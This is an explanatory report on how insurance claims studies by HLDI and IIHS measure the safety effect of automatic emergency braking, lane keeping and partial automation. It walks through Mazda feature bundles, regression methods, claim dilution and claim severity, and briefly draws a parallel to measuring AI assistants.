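# Insurance claims as a measure of driver assistance, and what they imply for measuring AI assistants

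## How driver assistance works and how insurance claims measure it

Driver assistance features help a person drive without taking over the driving. Some brake or steer for a moment when a crash is close. Others hold the car's speed and lane for miles while the driver watches the road. The simpler features have moved quickly from luxury cars to cheap ones. Matt Moore's *The Future of Automobiles and Automobile Insurance* (2019) compares a 2000 Mercedes-Benz priced at $73,095 with a 2018 Chevrolet priced at $18,015. Both came with forward collision warning, which alerts the driver when the car is closing too fast on the one ahead. Moore works at the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a research organisation that auto insurers fund. HLDI holds claims records for most insured cars in the United States and uses them to study whether cars with a given feature crash less than similar cars without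 it.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted enough, clearly cuts claims. Systems that also steer do much more of the driving, but they add little benefit that can be detected in claims. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, reviewed the evidence and reported that collision warning with AEB lowers the risk of rear-end crashes by up to 50%, while HLDI's claims studies of Nissans and BMWs found no further drop once the car could also hold its lane. The more capable systems may prevent no extra crashes, or claims data may not reveal the ones they prevent. Anyone who wants to judge AI assistants (AI systems that do part of a task while a person stays responsible for the result) from records of harm will face the same question, which car insurance researchers began working on more than a decade earlier.

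### Features that step in and features that share the driving

A crash avoidance feature warns the driver or intervenes briefly in an emergency, and AEB is the best-studied example. HLDI's *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025) describes how an early version works. A radar or laser sensor tracks the distance to the vehicle ahead. If a collision looks possible, the car gives a forward collision warning with a light and a sound. If one looks imminent, the car brakes. If the driver brakes in time but too gently, the system adds force. Later versions also react to pedestrians, and a rear version stops a car reversing at walking pace when it is about to hit something.

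Lane departure prevention uses a camera to detect the painted lane lines, and when the car seems to be drifting across one by accident, the electric power steering pushes it back. Lane departure warning only sounds an alarm or shakes the wheel. On the Nissans and BMWs in Cicchino's study, these features worked only above roughly 40 miles per hour, so they did nothing in a car park or on a slow street.

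Adaptive cruise control (ACC) works continuously, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The driver sets a speed and a following distance, and the car keeps both by accelerating and braking as traffic changes. Lane centring continuously steers the car to keep it in the middle of the lane, whereas lane departure prevention acts only when the car reaches the edge.

Engineers sort these combinations on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale from 0 to 5. A car with only emergency features is at Level 0, because the driver still does all the continuous driving. ACC alone is Level 1. ACC with lane centring is Level 2, or partial automation, in which the car handles steering and speed while the driver must supervise and be ready to take over. Makers sell it under names such as Autopilot, ProPILOT Assist and Super Cruise. According to Cicchino, more than half of new vehicle series in the United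 States offered it in 2023, as standard or as an option. Level 3 is the first level at which the driver may look away, and then only under set conditions. The first system certified at Level 3 in the United States was Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot. Moore (2025), in *ADAS and Automated Driving*, listed it at 2,500 dollars a year, on top of a car costing more than 100,000 dollars.

A Level 2 system by definition needs a driver to supervise it, and Moore listed the limitations the driver has to cover for. ACC typically does not slow for traffic lights or signs, and it may react too late when another car cuts in. Lane centring fails where the lane lines stop, as they do across an intersection, and some versions cannot manage a sharp curve. The system can return control to the driver without warning. Emergency features leave the driver's job unchanged and act only when the driver has made a mistake,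 but partial automation changes the job from driving to watching a machine drive. Its effect on safety depends on how well people watch.

There is still a decent argument that partial automation should prevent crashes. Continuous control could keep a dangerous situation from forming, whereas AEB can respond only after one has formed. In studies that Cicchino cites, drivers using ACC kept longer gaps and braked hard less often. But ACC would mainly help with rear-end crashes and lane centring with lane departures, which AEB and lane departure prevention already address. To show an extra benefit, partial automation has to prevent crashes that the emergency features miss, with much the same sensors.

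### The two institutes and their data

HLDI shares a president and a mission with its sister organisation, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Three insurance associations founded IIHS in 1959 to support other people's safety work. According to IIHS's *Who we are*, it became a research organisation a decade later under William Haddon Jr., a physician who had been the first federal highway safety chief. HLDI followed in 1972. IIHS crash-tests cars, rates them for buyers and studies drivers and roads, while HLDI studies insurance losses.

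Member insurers fund all of IIHS-HLDI's work, each in proportion to the liability premiums it collects. According to IIHS-HLDI's *Membership*, members together collect 94% of US private passenger auto liability premiums. A smaller group of members, with about 85% of premiums, sends HLDI its policy and claims data. The records run from 1981 to 2025. In 2019, Moore gave the same 85% figure for the database and reported that HLDI was processing 320 million insurance transactions a month.

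Insurers fund HLDI. They sell no cars, so HLDI has no obvious reason to favour a particular maker, and they want to know which vehicles cost them money. However, IIHS has rated cars on front crash prevention since 2013 and joined the federal safety agency in announcing a voluntary commitment by car makers to fit AEB as standard, so it has some stake in finding that the technology works. In HLDI's favour, it has also published many disappointing results, including those on partial automation. Access to the data is a harder problem than funding, because HLDI opens its loss database to member insurers, and most outside researchers can read the published estimates but cannot rerun them.

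### Five coverages, five views of a crash

A US car insurance policy consists of separate promises, each called a coverage. HLDI's studies of driver assistance use five of them. A sixth, comprehensive coverage, pays for theft and similar losses. The table follows the definitions in HLDI's Mazda study and adds a last column to show where the losses from a typical crash fall.

| Coverage | What it pays for | Where HLDI analyses it | Example |
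|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Damage to the insured driver's own car | All states | The driver hits a pole |
| Property damage liability (PDL) | Damage the insured driver causes to other people's vehicles or property | All states except Michigan | The driver runs into the back of another car |
| Bodily injury liability (BI) | Injuries the insured driver causes to people outside the insured car | 33 states | Someone in the car ahead hurts their neck |
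| Medical payment (MedPay) | Injuries to the insured driver and passengers | The same 33 states | The driver leaves the road and a passenger breaks an arm |
| Personal injury protection (PIP) | Injuries to people in the insured car, up to a limit, whoever was at fault | 17 other states | The same broken arm, in a no-fault state |

The injury rows differ from state to state because state laws differ. In the 33 states with a traditional tort system, the driver who caused the crash is first responsible for paying for injuries, so an injured person claims against that driver's BI coverage. In the 17 no-fault states, each person's own insurer pays first, through PIP, regardless of who was to blame. HLDI leaves the District of Columbia out of its injury analyses because the District's system mixes the two. Michigan is left out of the PDL row because it also applies no-fault rules to vehicle damage.

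One crash can therefore produce several claims. Suppose a driver in a tort state looks down at a phone and hits the car in front. The driver's insurer may pay for the other car under PDL, the other driver's neck injury under BI and the damage to its own customer's car under collision. AEB is designed to prevent this kind of crash, so its effect should show most in PDL and BI claims. If the driver instead drifts off an empty road into a tree, the result is a collision claim and perhaps a MedPay claim, but no PDL claim unless the tree belongs to somebody. Because collision coverage applies to almost everything the insured car hits, a feature that prevents only one kind of crash reduces collision claims by a smaller share.

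Injury claims are also rarer than damage claims, and they are divided further between tort and no-fault states. In the same Mazda data, the fullest set of features was associated with a 21% fall in BI claims, but IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) notes that the fall was not statistically significant. A fall of that size in PDL claims would have been unmistakable.

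### From a list of cars to a percentage

HLDI's Mazda study, the newest full account of the method, shows how a claims study goes.

HLDI can work out a car's make, model and year from its 17-character vehicle identification number (VIN), but not its optional equipment, so it asks the car maker which cars were built with which features. Mazda sent the VINs of every 2015–23 car with at least one of the features under study. HLDI assumed that any Mazda missing from the list had none of them, and used those cars as the comparison group. If a maker's list has gaps, some cars in the comparison group actually have the feature, which would make the feature look less effective than it is.

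HLDI then matches the VINs to insurance records. It measures exposure, the amount of activity over which harm could have occurred, in insured vehicle years. One insured vehicle year is one car insured for a year, or two cars insured for six months each. The Mazda study had 11.3 million insured vehicle years under collision coverage. Claim frequency is the number of claims divided by insured vehicle years.

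Makers sell features in packages, and one camera may serve several features, so some never appear alone. Nearly all Mazdas with ACC also had lane departure warning and automatic high beams. Statistical methods can't separate the effects of features that always appear together, so HLDI excluded the few cars with unusual combinations and assigned the rest to one of six feature bundles, from A (AEB with forward collision warning) to F (nearly everything). Four other features, including blind spot detection with rear cross traffic alert, varied enough for HLDI to estimate their effects separately.

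The last step is a regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding other influences on claims fixed. Claims are counts, usually zero and now and then one or two in a year, and the standard tool for counts is Poisson regression. The actuarial textbook chapter *Chapter 8 Risk Classification* presents it as a prominent method for pricing insurance. HLDI's version, written out, is:

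$$Y_i \sim \text{Poisson}(\mu_i)$$

$$\log \mu_i = \log E_i + \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{calendar year}} + \beta_{\text{model and year}} + \beta_{\text{state}} + \beta_{\text{density}} + \beta_{\text{age}} + \beta_{\text{gender}} + \beta_{\text{marital}} + \beta_{\text{risk}} + \beta_{\text{deductible}} + \sum_k \gamma_k x_{ik}$$

Here *i* is a group of cars and drivers with the same characteristics. *Y* is the number of claims the group files, μ is the number the model predicts, and *E* is the group's exposure. Each β is an adjustment for one characteristic, such as the state where the owner keeps the car, the number of registered vehicles per square mile, or the age of the rated driver (the person whose details the insurer uses to price the policy). "Risk" is whether the policy is standard or nonstandard. The model includes the deductible, the part of a repair bill the customer pays, only for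 collision coverage. Each *x* is 1 if the cars have a given feature or bundle and 0 if they don't, and γ, which the study estimates, is the effect of that feature or bundle.

The logarithm on the left is the log link. It makes the adjustments multiply when converted back into claims, so a feature changes the claim rate by a percentage. That percentage is assumed to be the same for a careful driver in Iowa as for a careless one in Los Angeles. A feature might well help the careless driver more, in which case the model's estimate would be an average of the two effects.

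HLDI converts a coefficient to a percentage change by taking its exponential and subtracting one. For example, the coefficient for Bundle A on collision claim frequency was −0.0265, and exp(−0.0265) − 1 = −0.026, or 2.6% fewer collision claims.

The full table of coefficients shows how small that is in practice. One example is a 2016 four-wheel-drive Mazda CX-5 in a densely populated part of California in 2023, with a married woman in her thirties as the rated driver and a deductible between 251 and 500 dollars. Adding the intercept (−8.3307) and the coefficient for that car (−0.4142) gives −8.7449, whose exponential is 0.000159. That number makes sense as claims per insured day, which comes to about 5.8 claims per 100 cars over a year. Bundle A lowers this to about 5.7. Insurers would have to track about 660 such cars for a year to see, on average, one fewer claim. This is why these studies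 need millions of vehicle years, and why no driver could learn from experience whether a feature with an effect this small works.

The other coefficients are far larger. Rated drivers under 25 had 30% more collision claims than those in their thirties, and single drivers had 20% more than married ones. Drivers in Ohio had 30% fewer than drivers in California. Differences like these can outweigh the effect of a feature. If half of the drivers in one group were married and 65% in another, the second group would file about 2.7% fewer collision claims in identical cars, which is as large as the whole effect of Bundle A. The study therefore controls for many such factors, but only those that an insurer records. People who pay extra for safety equipment may be more cautious in ways that age and marital status do not capture, and HLDI lists this among the study's limitations.

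### How sure the estimate is

Each coefficient has a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary if a different set of crashes had happened by chance. For Bundle A it is 0.0059. Adding and subtracting about two standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.0380 to −0.0150, or between 3.7% and 1.5% fewer claims. If researchers repeated the study many times on new data, about 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true value. HLDI calls a result statistically significant when the interval excludes zero. The interval accounts only for chance, so it would be just as narrow if cautious buyers explained the entire difference.

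The precision of an estimate depends more on having similar cars with and without a feature than on the amount of data, so a feature's effect becomes harder to measure as the feature becomes universal. In the Mazda study, Bundle D, which included AEB that also detects pedestrians, covered 32% of the exposure, against 13% for Bundle A, but its standard error was nine times as large. Mazda made this kind of AEB standard from 2019, so few cars of the same model and year lacked it. The estimate for Bundle D was 16% fewer collision claims, with an interval from about 25% to 7% fewer.

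Ten bundles and features across five coverages give 50 estimates of claim frequency. If none of the features did anything, we would still expect two or three of the estimates to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance. An isolated result, such as the 6% rise in PDL claims with Mazda's Traffic Sign Recognition, therefore deserves less trust than a reduction that appears in several coverages.

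HLDI also combines its studies of different makers into a single figure for each type of feature, using inverse variance weighting. It weights each maker's estimate by one divided by the square of its standard error, so more precise estimates count for more. If the two Mazda coefficients above came from different makers, their weights would be roughly 28,700 and 340, and the pooled coefficient would be −0.028, or 2.8% fewer claims. A plain average would give about 10% fewer. This weighting makes sense if every maker's feature has the same underlying effect and the estimates differ only by chance. But makers' systems differ in their sensors and in the speeds at which they work, so a pooled figure mostly describes the makers with the most data.

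### Fewer claims, dearer claims

Insurers care about claim severity, the average payment per claim, as well as claim frequency. HLDI models severity with a Gamma regression, again with a log link. The Gamma distribution suits payments because they are never negative and most are modest, with a long tail of very large ones. Multiplying frequency by severity gives overall losses, the payment per insured vehicle year.

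Crash avoidance features often raise severity, which regularly confuses debates about whether they are worth having. One reason is that a bumper with a radar behind it costs more to replace. The other is that preventing small claims raises the average of those that remain. For example, if half of 100 claims are for 2,000 dollars and half are for 8,000, the average is 5,000. A feature that prevents 20 of the small claims leaves 80 with an average of 5,750 dollars. Severity has risen by 15% although no repair has become more expensive, and overall losses have fallen by 8%.

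IIHS gives both causes for the pattern in the Mazda data. With Bundle A, PDL claims were 13% less frequent but cost about 4% more each, and overall PDL losses fell by 10%. Under collision coverage, a 3% drop in frequency and a 4% rise in severity cancelled out. CollisionWeek's *IIHS-HLDI’s Moore Says Crash Avoidance Systems Lower Overall Losses* (2026) reports an August 2026 commentary in which Moore returned to this point, saying that cars with sensors cost more per repair but less in total.

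HLDI also uses claim size as a rough measure of how violent crashes were. It sorts claims into low, middle and high payments and estimates the change in frequency for each group. It has to move the boundaries every year because payments change. The median collision payment on a Mazda, for example, rose from 1,767 dollars in 2014 to 4,750 in 2024. If a feature reduces only the low-payment claims, it is probably preventing low-speed crashes, though claim size doesn't show what happened in them.

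### What the claims records leave out

In most cases the records do not include the type of crash. HLDI counts every collision claim, including those that the feature could never have prevented. The effect is dilution: the measured reduction shrinks when most of the counted crashes lie outside what the feature can affect. Roughly,

$$\text{measured reduction} = \text{share of crashes the feature could prevent} \times \text{reduction within that share}$$

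AEB can have a large effect by this formula. Front-to-rear crashes, its target, made up 41% of the collision and PDL damage estimates in Moore's 2025 presentation. A feature that halved them and did nothing else would lower the total by about 20%, which a claims study would easily detect. Partial automation can have much less effect if it runs only on interstates, the motorways it suits best. Moore put the lane departures and rear-end collisions on those roads at 6% of all crashes in 2022. Halving them would lower the total by 3%, about as much as the difference in marital status in the example above. The 41% is a share of repair estimates and the 6% is a share of crashes, but the gap is too wide for that to matter. A claims study could therefore miss the effect of a Level 2 system that worked very well.

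The records also don't show what kind of road a crash happened on. HLDI knows where the owner keeps the car and how many vehicles are registered nearby, but not whether the crash was on a motorway or outside a supermarket. According to Cicchino, interstates carried 26% of US miles in 2021 and had 10% of the crashes. People who buy partial automation may do more of their driving on interstates, which would lower their claim rates for reasons unrelated to the system. Counting insured vehicle years adds to the problem, because a car driven 5,000 miles a year counts the same as one driven 20,000. HLDI can partly correct for mileage with odometer readings from CARFAX, a company that compiles vehicle histories. Cicchino used those readings to estimate miles travelled, but they don't show which roads the cars were driven on.

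Small crashes are missing too. Drivers don't file collision claims for damage that costs less than their deductible. In the Mazda data, customers with deductibles above 1,000 dollars filed 38% fewer collision claims than those with deductibles of 251 to 500 dollars. Some of them may drive more carefully, but many must have paid for small repairs themselves. Finally, the rated driver may not be the person who was driving.

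The most serious omission for the puzzle about partial automation is whether the system was on, because the maker's list shows only that the car had it. This hardly matters for AEB, which is on unless someone turns it off, and few people do. Moore reported that in two studies of cars at dealerships, from 2018 and 2024, front crash prevention was on in an average of 93% of cars. Lane departure systems were on in 51% of cars in the first study and 87% in the second, so the older claims results for lane features include many cars whose drivers had turned them off. Partial automation is off until the driver switches it on for each trip, and drivers use it mostly on motorways. A claims study of Level 2 therefore compares cars that have the system, whether or not it was on, with cars that don't, and most of the crashes in both groups happen on roads where drivers seldom use the system.

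## Claims studies of automatic braking and lane keeping

AEB should be the easiest driver assistance feature to find in insurance records, because nearly every driver leaves it on and it targets the most common type of crash. Lane departure features target rarer crashes, and for years about half of drivers switched them off. HLDI has found large effects for braking and hardly any for lane keeping. Its December 2025 Mazda study has the most detailed results.

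### Six bundles of Mazda features

Each of HLDI's six Mazda bundles has roughly the features of the one before it, plus more. About 40% of the 11.3 million insured vehicle years came from cars with no bundle. The percentages below are changes in claim frequency relative to those cars, adjusted for model, year, place and rated driver.

| Bundle | What it adds | Share of exposure | Collision claims | PDL claims | BI claims |
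|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Front AEB with forward collision warning | 13% | −3% | −13% | −9% |
| B | ACC, lane departure warning, automatic high beams | 3% | −4% | −16% | −18% |
| C | Lane departure prevention | 5% | −5% | −19% | −21% |
| D | Front AEB that also detects pedestrians | 32% | −16% | −30% | Lower, not significant |
| E | Driver Attention Alert | 5% | −13% | −23% | Higher, not significant |
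| F | Rear AEB | 2% | −17% | −39% | −21%, not significant |

Every collision and PDL figure in the table is statistically significant. PDL claims fall much further than collision claims, as expected of a feature that stops drivers from hitting the car ahead.

The gap between the two coverages also limits how much of the reduction could come from careful people buying safety features. Careful drivers should have fewer claims of every kind, including for hitting poles and trees. But cars with Bundle A had only 3% fewer collision claims, and their MedPay and PIP claims did not change significantly. If caution lowers collision and PDL claims by about the same proportion, it can explain at most 3 points of the 13-point reduction in PDL claims, and AEB or its warning must account for the rest. The figures already include the effect of any extra risk that drivers take because they feel protected.

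The largest drop in PDL claims is between Bundles C and D. Cars with Bundle D had about 14% fewer claims than cars with Bundle C (0.70 ÷ 0.81 = 0.86). The only listed addition is pedestrian detection, which can't explain the drop because PDL covers damage to vehicles and property. Mazda was refining its AEB while it added features, and IIHS thinks the updated version was probably better at avoiding other vehicles too.

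Track tests make that plausible. The motoring organisation AAA (2024) compared 2017 and 2018 models with 2024 models at speeds up to 35 mph. The older cars avoided 51% of collisions and the newer ones avoided all of them. The older cars did worse at higher speeds, avoiding 73% of collisions at 12 mph, 47% at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph. According to Moore, 59% of police-reported rear-end crashes happen on roads with speed limits between 30 and 45 mph, where the early systems were weak.

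Bundle F, which adds rear AEB to Bundle E, is associated with about 21% fewer PDL claims than Bundle E (0.61 ÷ 0.77 = 0.79). That is a large effect for a feature that works only when the car is reversing at 2 to 4 mph, but many claims begin in car parks. IIHS's *GM’s rear autobrake reduces crashes* (2017) reports a similar earlier result for another maker. Cadillacs with rear AEB had 26% fewer PDL claims and 13% fewer collision claims than the same models without it, after HLDI controlled for their other safety features.

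### Two features that did not help

Driver Attention Alert looks for signs of fatigue and tells the driver to take a break. PDL claims were down 23% and collision claims 13% for cars with Bundle E, which included the alert, compared with 30% and 16% for cars with Bundle D. HLDI points out that the alert starts only after about 20 minutes of driving between 41 and 86 mph and may not work where lane markings are unclear, so it had few chances to prevent a claim.

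That explains the lack of a gain but not a loss, and an alert that suggests a rest is unlikely to cause crashes. The dip more likely reflects chance or the particular versions of each model on which Mazda offered the alert. Two bundles can therefore differ by several points even when no real effect causes the difference.

Traffic Sign Recognition had even worse results. It reads speed limits and other signs, shows them to the driver and can warn about speeding. Cars with it had 6% more PDL claims, a statistically significant increase, and 1% more collision claims, which was not significant. These cars made up only 3% of the exposure, and all were 2021–23 models.

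HLDI suggests that obstructed signs and drivers' own settings may explain the absence of a benefit, and the settings are a good candidate. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention*, sent observers to dealership service centres to record how owners had set their cars. Of the Mazdas with a speed warning system, 77% had the sign display on, 22% the visual warning and only 2% the audible warning. Most of these drivers saw only a small picture of a speed limit sign, which is unlikely to change how fast anyone drives. The picture is also unlikely to make them hit more cars, so the 6% rise is probably one of the chance results to expect among 50 estimates.

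### Results across makers

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) pooled its studies of different carmakers in a 2023 compendium. Cars with forward collision warning alone had 9.0% fewer property damage liability claims and 17.3% fewer bodily injury liability claims. Front and rear automatic emergency braking each reduced property damage liability claims by more than 9.0%, as one would expect, since a warning works only if the driver reacts to it. Lane departure warning had no reliable effect.

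The larger figure for injuries makes sense for a feature aimed at rear-end crashes. A car park scrape can lead to a PDL claim but rarely hurts anyone, so crashes that a forward-facing sensor can't prevent make up less of the BI total. As expected, rear AEB shows the opposite pattern. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet reports an HLDI study in which it reduced property damage claims a lot but injury claims relatively little, because cars reverse slowly.

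A pooled figure combines systems that behave quite differently. According to Moore, Mazda's early Smart City Brake Support worked between 2 and 18 mph, while one General Motors warning system worked only above 25 mph, so an average of their results would not accurately describe either one. For a General Motors package that combined collision warning, automatic emergency braking, adaptive cruise control and lane features, IIHS reported reductions ranging from 5% for collision claims to 23% for personal injury protection claims.

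### Why halving rear-end crashes removes only a tenth of claims

PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness*, the largest study of its kind, found that AEB cuts rear-end crashes in police reports by about half. The reduction in PDL claims is smaller, at 9% or 13%, mostly because PDL also pays for cars that the driver reversed into, scraped while parking or struck at a junction, as well as for fences and garage doors.

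Suppose that 26 of every 100 PDL claims come from crashes that front AEB can affect. If AEB halves those claims, the total falls by 13 to 87, which matches the result for Bundle A. Better braking would not reduce the other 74 claims.

With the 41% share from Moore's repair estimates, claims would have fallen by about 20 in 100. Bundle A probably fell short because "half" is the top of the published range and because many front-to-rear crashes happened at speeds the early systems handled badly, as the AAA tests suggest.

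Collision coverage dilutes the effect further because it also pays when a driver hits a tree or a bollard. Reversing alone accounts for a large group of claims. According to HLDI figures in Automotive Fleet, claims for rear damage of less than 2,000 dollars made up 17% of all collision claims from 2010 to 2017 and totaled more than 8 billion dollars in estimated damage. If AEB halved only 6% of collision claims, the total number would fall by 3%.

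The same arithmetic casts some doubt on the estimate for Bundle D. Its 30% fall in PDL claims is larger than the 20% that halving front-to-rear crashes would give. To produce that fall alone, AEB would have to prevent about 73% of those crashes (0.30 ÷ 0.41). The estimate is possible, because newer AEB may well prevent more than half of them and the bundle's lane features and ACC may also reduce claims. But it looks high, and it rests on a very small group of comparison cars.

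### Why lane features barely show up

Lane departure features could in principle address as many as 23% of fatal crashes involving passenger vehicles, according to IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024). But they have reduced claims far less than AEB has. IIHS says this is because the features address sideswipes, head-on crashes and cars running off the road, which are much less common than front-to-rear crashes, especially minor ones, and because many drivers found the alerts annoying and switched them off.

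Both reasons enter the dilution formula as factors:

$$\text{measured reduction} = \text{share of claims from lane departures} \times \text{share of drivers with the feature on} \times \text{reduction among those drivers}$$

Cox and colleagues cite studies of police-reported crashes in which lane departure warning was associated with 3% to 11% fewer lane departure crashes. Some of the cars in those studies had the warning off. If half of the drivers had it off and it did nothing for them, an 11% reduction overall means about 22% among drivers who had it on. If, for illustration, lane departures cause 10% of claims, the measured reduction in claims would be 0.10 × 0.51 × 0.22, or about 1.1%. HLDI's margin of error for Bundle A, the most precisely measured of the Mazda bundles, was about 1.2 points either way, so even a very large study could not distinguish an effect of this size from chance.

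The 51% figure comes from a 2018 study by IIHS researchers, based on observations from 2016. Cox and colleagues repeated it in 2023 at ten dealerships in the Washington, DC, area, where observers checked the settings of cars that customers left for service. They recorded lane departure settings on 2,384 cars from six makers and found the feature turned on in 87%.

Several changes in design probably contributed to the rise:

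- In 2016, 44% of the cars could steer back into the lane as well as warn. In 2023, 99% could. Cars with lane departure prevention were 54% more likely to have the system on than cars with a warning alone.
- In 2016, drivers could turn the system off with one button in every model but one. By 2023 a little over half of the cars required a trip through a settings menu, and those cars were 15% more likely to have the system on.
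- Most of the makers in the 2023 study had replaced beeps with vibration. Drivers dislike the sound partly because it goes off in ordinary driving, for instance when they change lanes without signalling.

The 87% is probably too high for American cars as a whole, because Mazda and Volvo each supplied about a third of the sample and their owners rarely turn these systems off. Rates ranged from 56% to 99% across makers. Among Fords with lane departure prevention, only 35% had the steering function on, and another 42% had only the warning on. Still, usage rose at Ford, Honda and Volvo, the three makers in both studies whose earlier rates left room for an increase.

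The effect would be hard to see even with higher usage. In the example above, usage of 87% instead of 51% gives a reduction of about 1.9%. The Mazda data allow a rough check, because 99% of the Mazdas that Cox and colleagues observed had the lane system on in some form. Bundle C adds lane departure prevention to Bundle B, and cars with Bundle C had about 2% fewer collision claims and 4% fewer PDL claims than cars with Bundle B. The difference in collision claims is only about one and a half standard errors, treating the two estimates as independent. So even where almost every driver uses the system, the mix of crashes makes most of its effect hard to detect in claims.

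Claim frequency is a limited measure of safety because insurers receive far more claims for minor damage than for deaths. A feature that prevents a few very bad crashes can be worth a great deal to drivers while hardly changing claim frequency.

### Cheaper crashes disappear first

Crash avoidance features can raise claim severity both because their sensors are more expensive and because the claims they prevent are mostly cheap ones. The size of each effect matters to anyone deciding whether the features pay for themselves. The table separates the two effects using invented numbers for 100 claims.

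| | No feature | With feature | With feature, and sensors that add 500 dollars per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small claims (2,000 dollars each) | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Medium claims (8,000 dollars each) | 40 | 32 | 32 |
| Large claims (20,000 dollars each) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| All claims | 100 | 72 | 72 |
| Total paid, in dollars | 620,000 | 516,000 | 552,000 |
| Average per claim, in dollars | 6,200 | 7,167 | 7,667 |

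In the middle column, each crash costs the same as before, but the average claim rises by 16% because 20 of the 28 avoided claims were small. More expensive sensors bring the increase to 24%. The insurer still pays 11% less in total, and drivers have 28 fewer crashes.

In real data we see only the final average, so we need another way to separate the causes. Moore (2026), in *How crash avoidance tech simultaneously raises and slashes repair costs*, separates them by comparing coverages. Sensors on the insured car can raise the cost of repairing that car, which collision coverage pays for, but not the cost of repairing the car it hit, which property damage liability (PDL) coverage pays for.

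Moore applied this to an HLDI comparison of otherwise identical 2017–22 models with and without a bundle of features. The average collision claim was about 10% higher for the equipped cars, which could be due to their sensors. But the average PDL claim was also about 15% higher, which their sensors could not explain. Moore concluded that the equipped cars had avoided many low-speed bumps, so their remaining crashes were more violent on average.

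The comparison is good, but it doesn't account for the value of the other cars on the road. HLDI adjusts only for state and vehicle density, and people who buy well-equipped cars may live and drive among people with newer and more expensive cars, which cost more to repair when hit. This might explain part of the 15%.

Moore's figures for frequency and overall losses are:

| | Claim frequency | Claim severity | Overall losses |
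|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | about −10% | about +10% | about −5% |
| PDL | almost −40% | +15% | almost −30% |

The PDL row multiplies correctly (0.60 × 1.15 = 0.69), but the collision row's product (0.90 × 1.10 = 0.99, a saving of 1%) doesn't match the figure in the table, probably because of rounding. The PDL saving is clearly large, while the collision saving is small enough to depend on the rounding.

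The Mazda data show a different pattern. Cars with Bundle B had 16% fewer PDL claims, but the average PDL payment rose by only 1%, which was not significant. Collision claims were 4% less frequent, and the average collision payment rose by 6%. By Moore's reasoning, this suggests more expensive repairs to the Mazda itself more than a change in the mix of crashes. Overall PDL losses for Bundle B fell by 14%, while overall collision losses rose by 2%, which was not significant. The relative importance of repair costs and crash mix seems to vary by maker and bundle.

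HLDI broke down the Mazda claims by size and found that Bundles A, B and C were associated with more "high-severity" collision claims, defined as the costliest 10% each year. HLDI attributes this to early AEB doing little in fast crashes and to the equipped cars costing more to repair. The high-severity threshold in 2024 was $18,541, so a crash that costs $18,000 to repair in a car without sensors and $19,000 in a car with them counts as high-severity only in the second case.

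The PDL results support that reading, since PDL claims fell in all three size groups for every bundle. If the early bundles had led to more violent crashes, the damage to other people's cars should have risen too. The later bundles, D to F, also reduced high-severity collision claims, which fits the AAA finding that newer AEB works at higher speeds.

Sensors get more blame for repair bills than they deserve. In the same commentary, Moore notes that US repair prices have risen by more than 40% since 2020 and lists other causes, including larger vehicles, more elaborate headlights and the spread of all-wheel drive, turbocharged engines and electric powertrains. Unlike a turbocharger, AEB offsets at least part of its cost by preventing some crashes.

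### Bundles, newer cars and the shrinking comparison group

The hardest problem in these studies is separating the effects of features that makers sell together. A Mazda buyer could not get adaptive cruise control without automatic emergency braking (AEB), and rear AEB came only on cars that had the whole front package.

BMW made it harder to measure the effect of each feature because buyers who added adaptive cruise control (ACC) also got better automatic emergency braking (AEB). According to Moore, AEB on the BMWs without ACC used radar and worked up to 35 mph, while on those with ACC it combined several sensors and worked at all speeds. IIHS reports that the BMWs with partial automation also had the better front crash prevention, so Cicchino could not isolate the effect of partial automation on rear-end crashes.

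HLDI avoids the first difficulty by grouping features into bundles, but it then cannot tell which feature in a bundle had the effect. The second difficulty is that newer cars differ in other ways too. HLDI addresses this with a separate coefficient for each model and year, so it mainly compares 2018 CX-5s that have a bundle to 2018 CX-5s that do not. This prevents HLDI from crediting a feature with the benefits of a newer car, such as better headlights or tyres.

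The drawback is that HLDI needs unequipped cars of the same model and year, and a shortage of them gave Bundle D its wide margin of error. Bundle D had 16 times as much exposure as Bundle F, yet their standard errors for collision claims were almost the same (0.0544 against 0.0566), because the uncertainty came from the few late-model Mazdas without any bundle. Bundles D, E and F were all compared with those Mazdas, so anything unusual about the comparison cars would shift all three estimates in the same direction. The estimate of F's extra benefit over E is therefore easier to trust than the estimate of either bundle's total benefit.

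The coefficients for the cars themselves show a similar pattern. HLDI measures each model against the 2022 four-wheel-drive CX-5. The standard error is 0.0107 for the 2018 version of that car and 0.0558 for the 2017 version, probably because most 2018 cars already had the newer AEB and no 2017 cars did. Both the car and its AEB changed between 2017 and 2022, so the regression has little information for separating their effects.

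The other difficulty is that cautious drivers may be more likely to buy these features. A negative control can reveal this bias by comparing claims in conditions where the feature should have no effect. For example, curve-adaptive headlights turn with the steering wheel and should matter only in the dark. In a 2016 HLDI study of the 2010 Mazda 3, cars with these headlights had significantly fewer collision and PDL claims at night but no significant difference by day. If careful owners explained the result, their cars would have had fewer claims by day as well.

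The Mazda study's result for heads-up displays, which project speed and alerts onto the windscreen, is less convincing. The display was associated with 9% fewer bodily injury claims, the same reduction as automatic emergency braking with collision warning. HLDI thinks the display may help by keeping drivers' eyes on the road. That may be part of the explanation, but it is hard to believe that a display is as effective as automatic braking. Only 20% of the exposure came from cars with the display, so the people who bought it may simply be safer drivers.

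In the General Motors study, cars with parking alerts and a rear camera had 13% fewer MedPay claims, which are claims for injuries to people in the insured car. IIHS said it was not clear how systems for low-speed parking crashes could prevent such injuries. If there were fewer claims because the buyers were more careful, then careful buyers may also explain some of the benefit attributed to other features in the same studies.

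The claims evidence for AEB is still better than most, since the effect is large, appears across makers and is strongest in the coverages where it should be. But the effect is getting harder to measure this way because virtually every new car in the United States now has AEB, leaving almost none without it for comparison. HLDI has found that a feature typically takes decades to reach most vehicles on the road, so older cars without AEB will be around for a long time, but their model years make them unsuitable for comparison with current cars.

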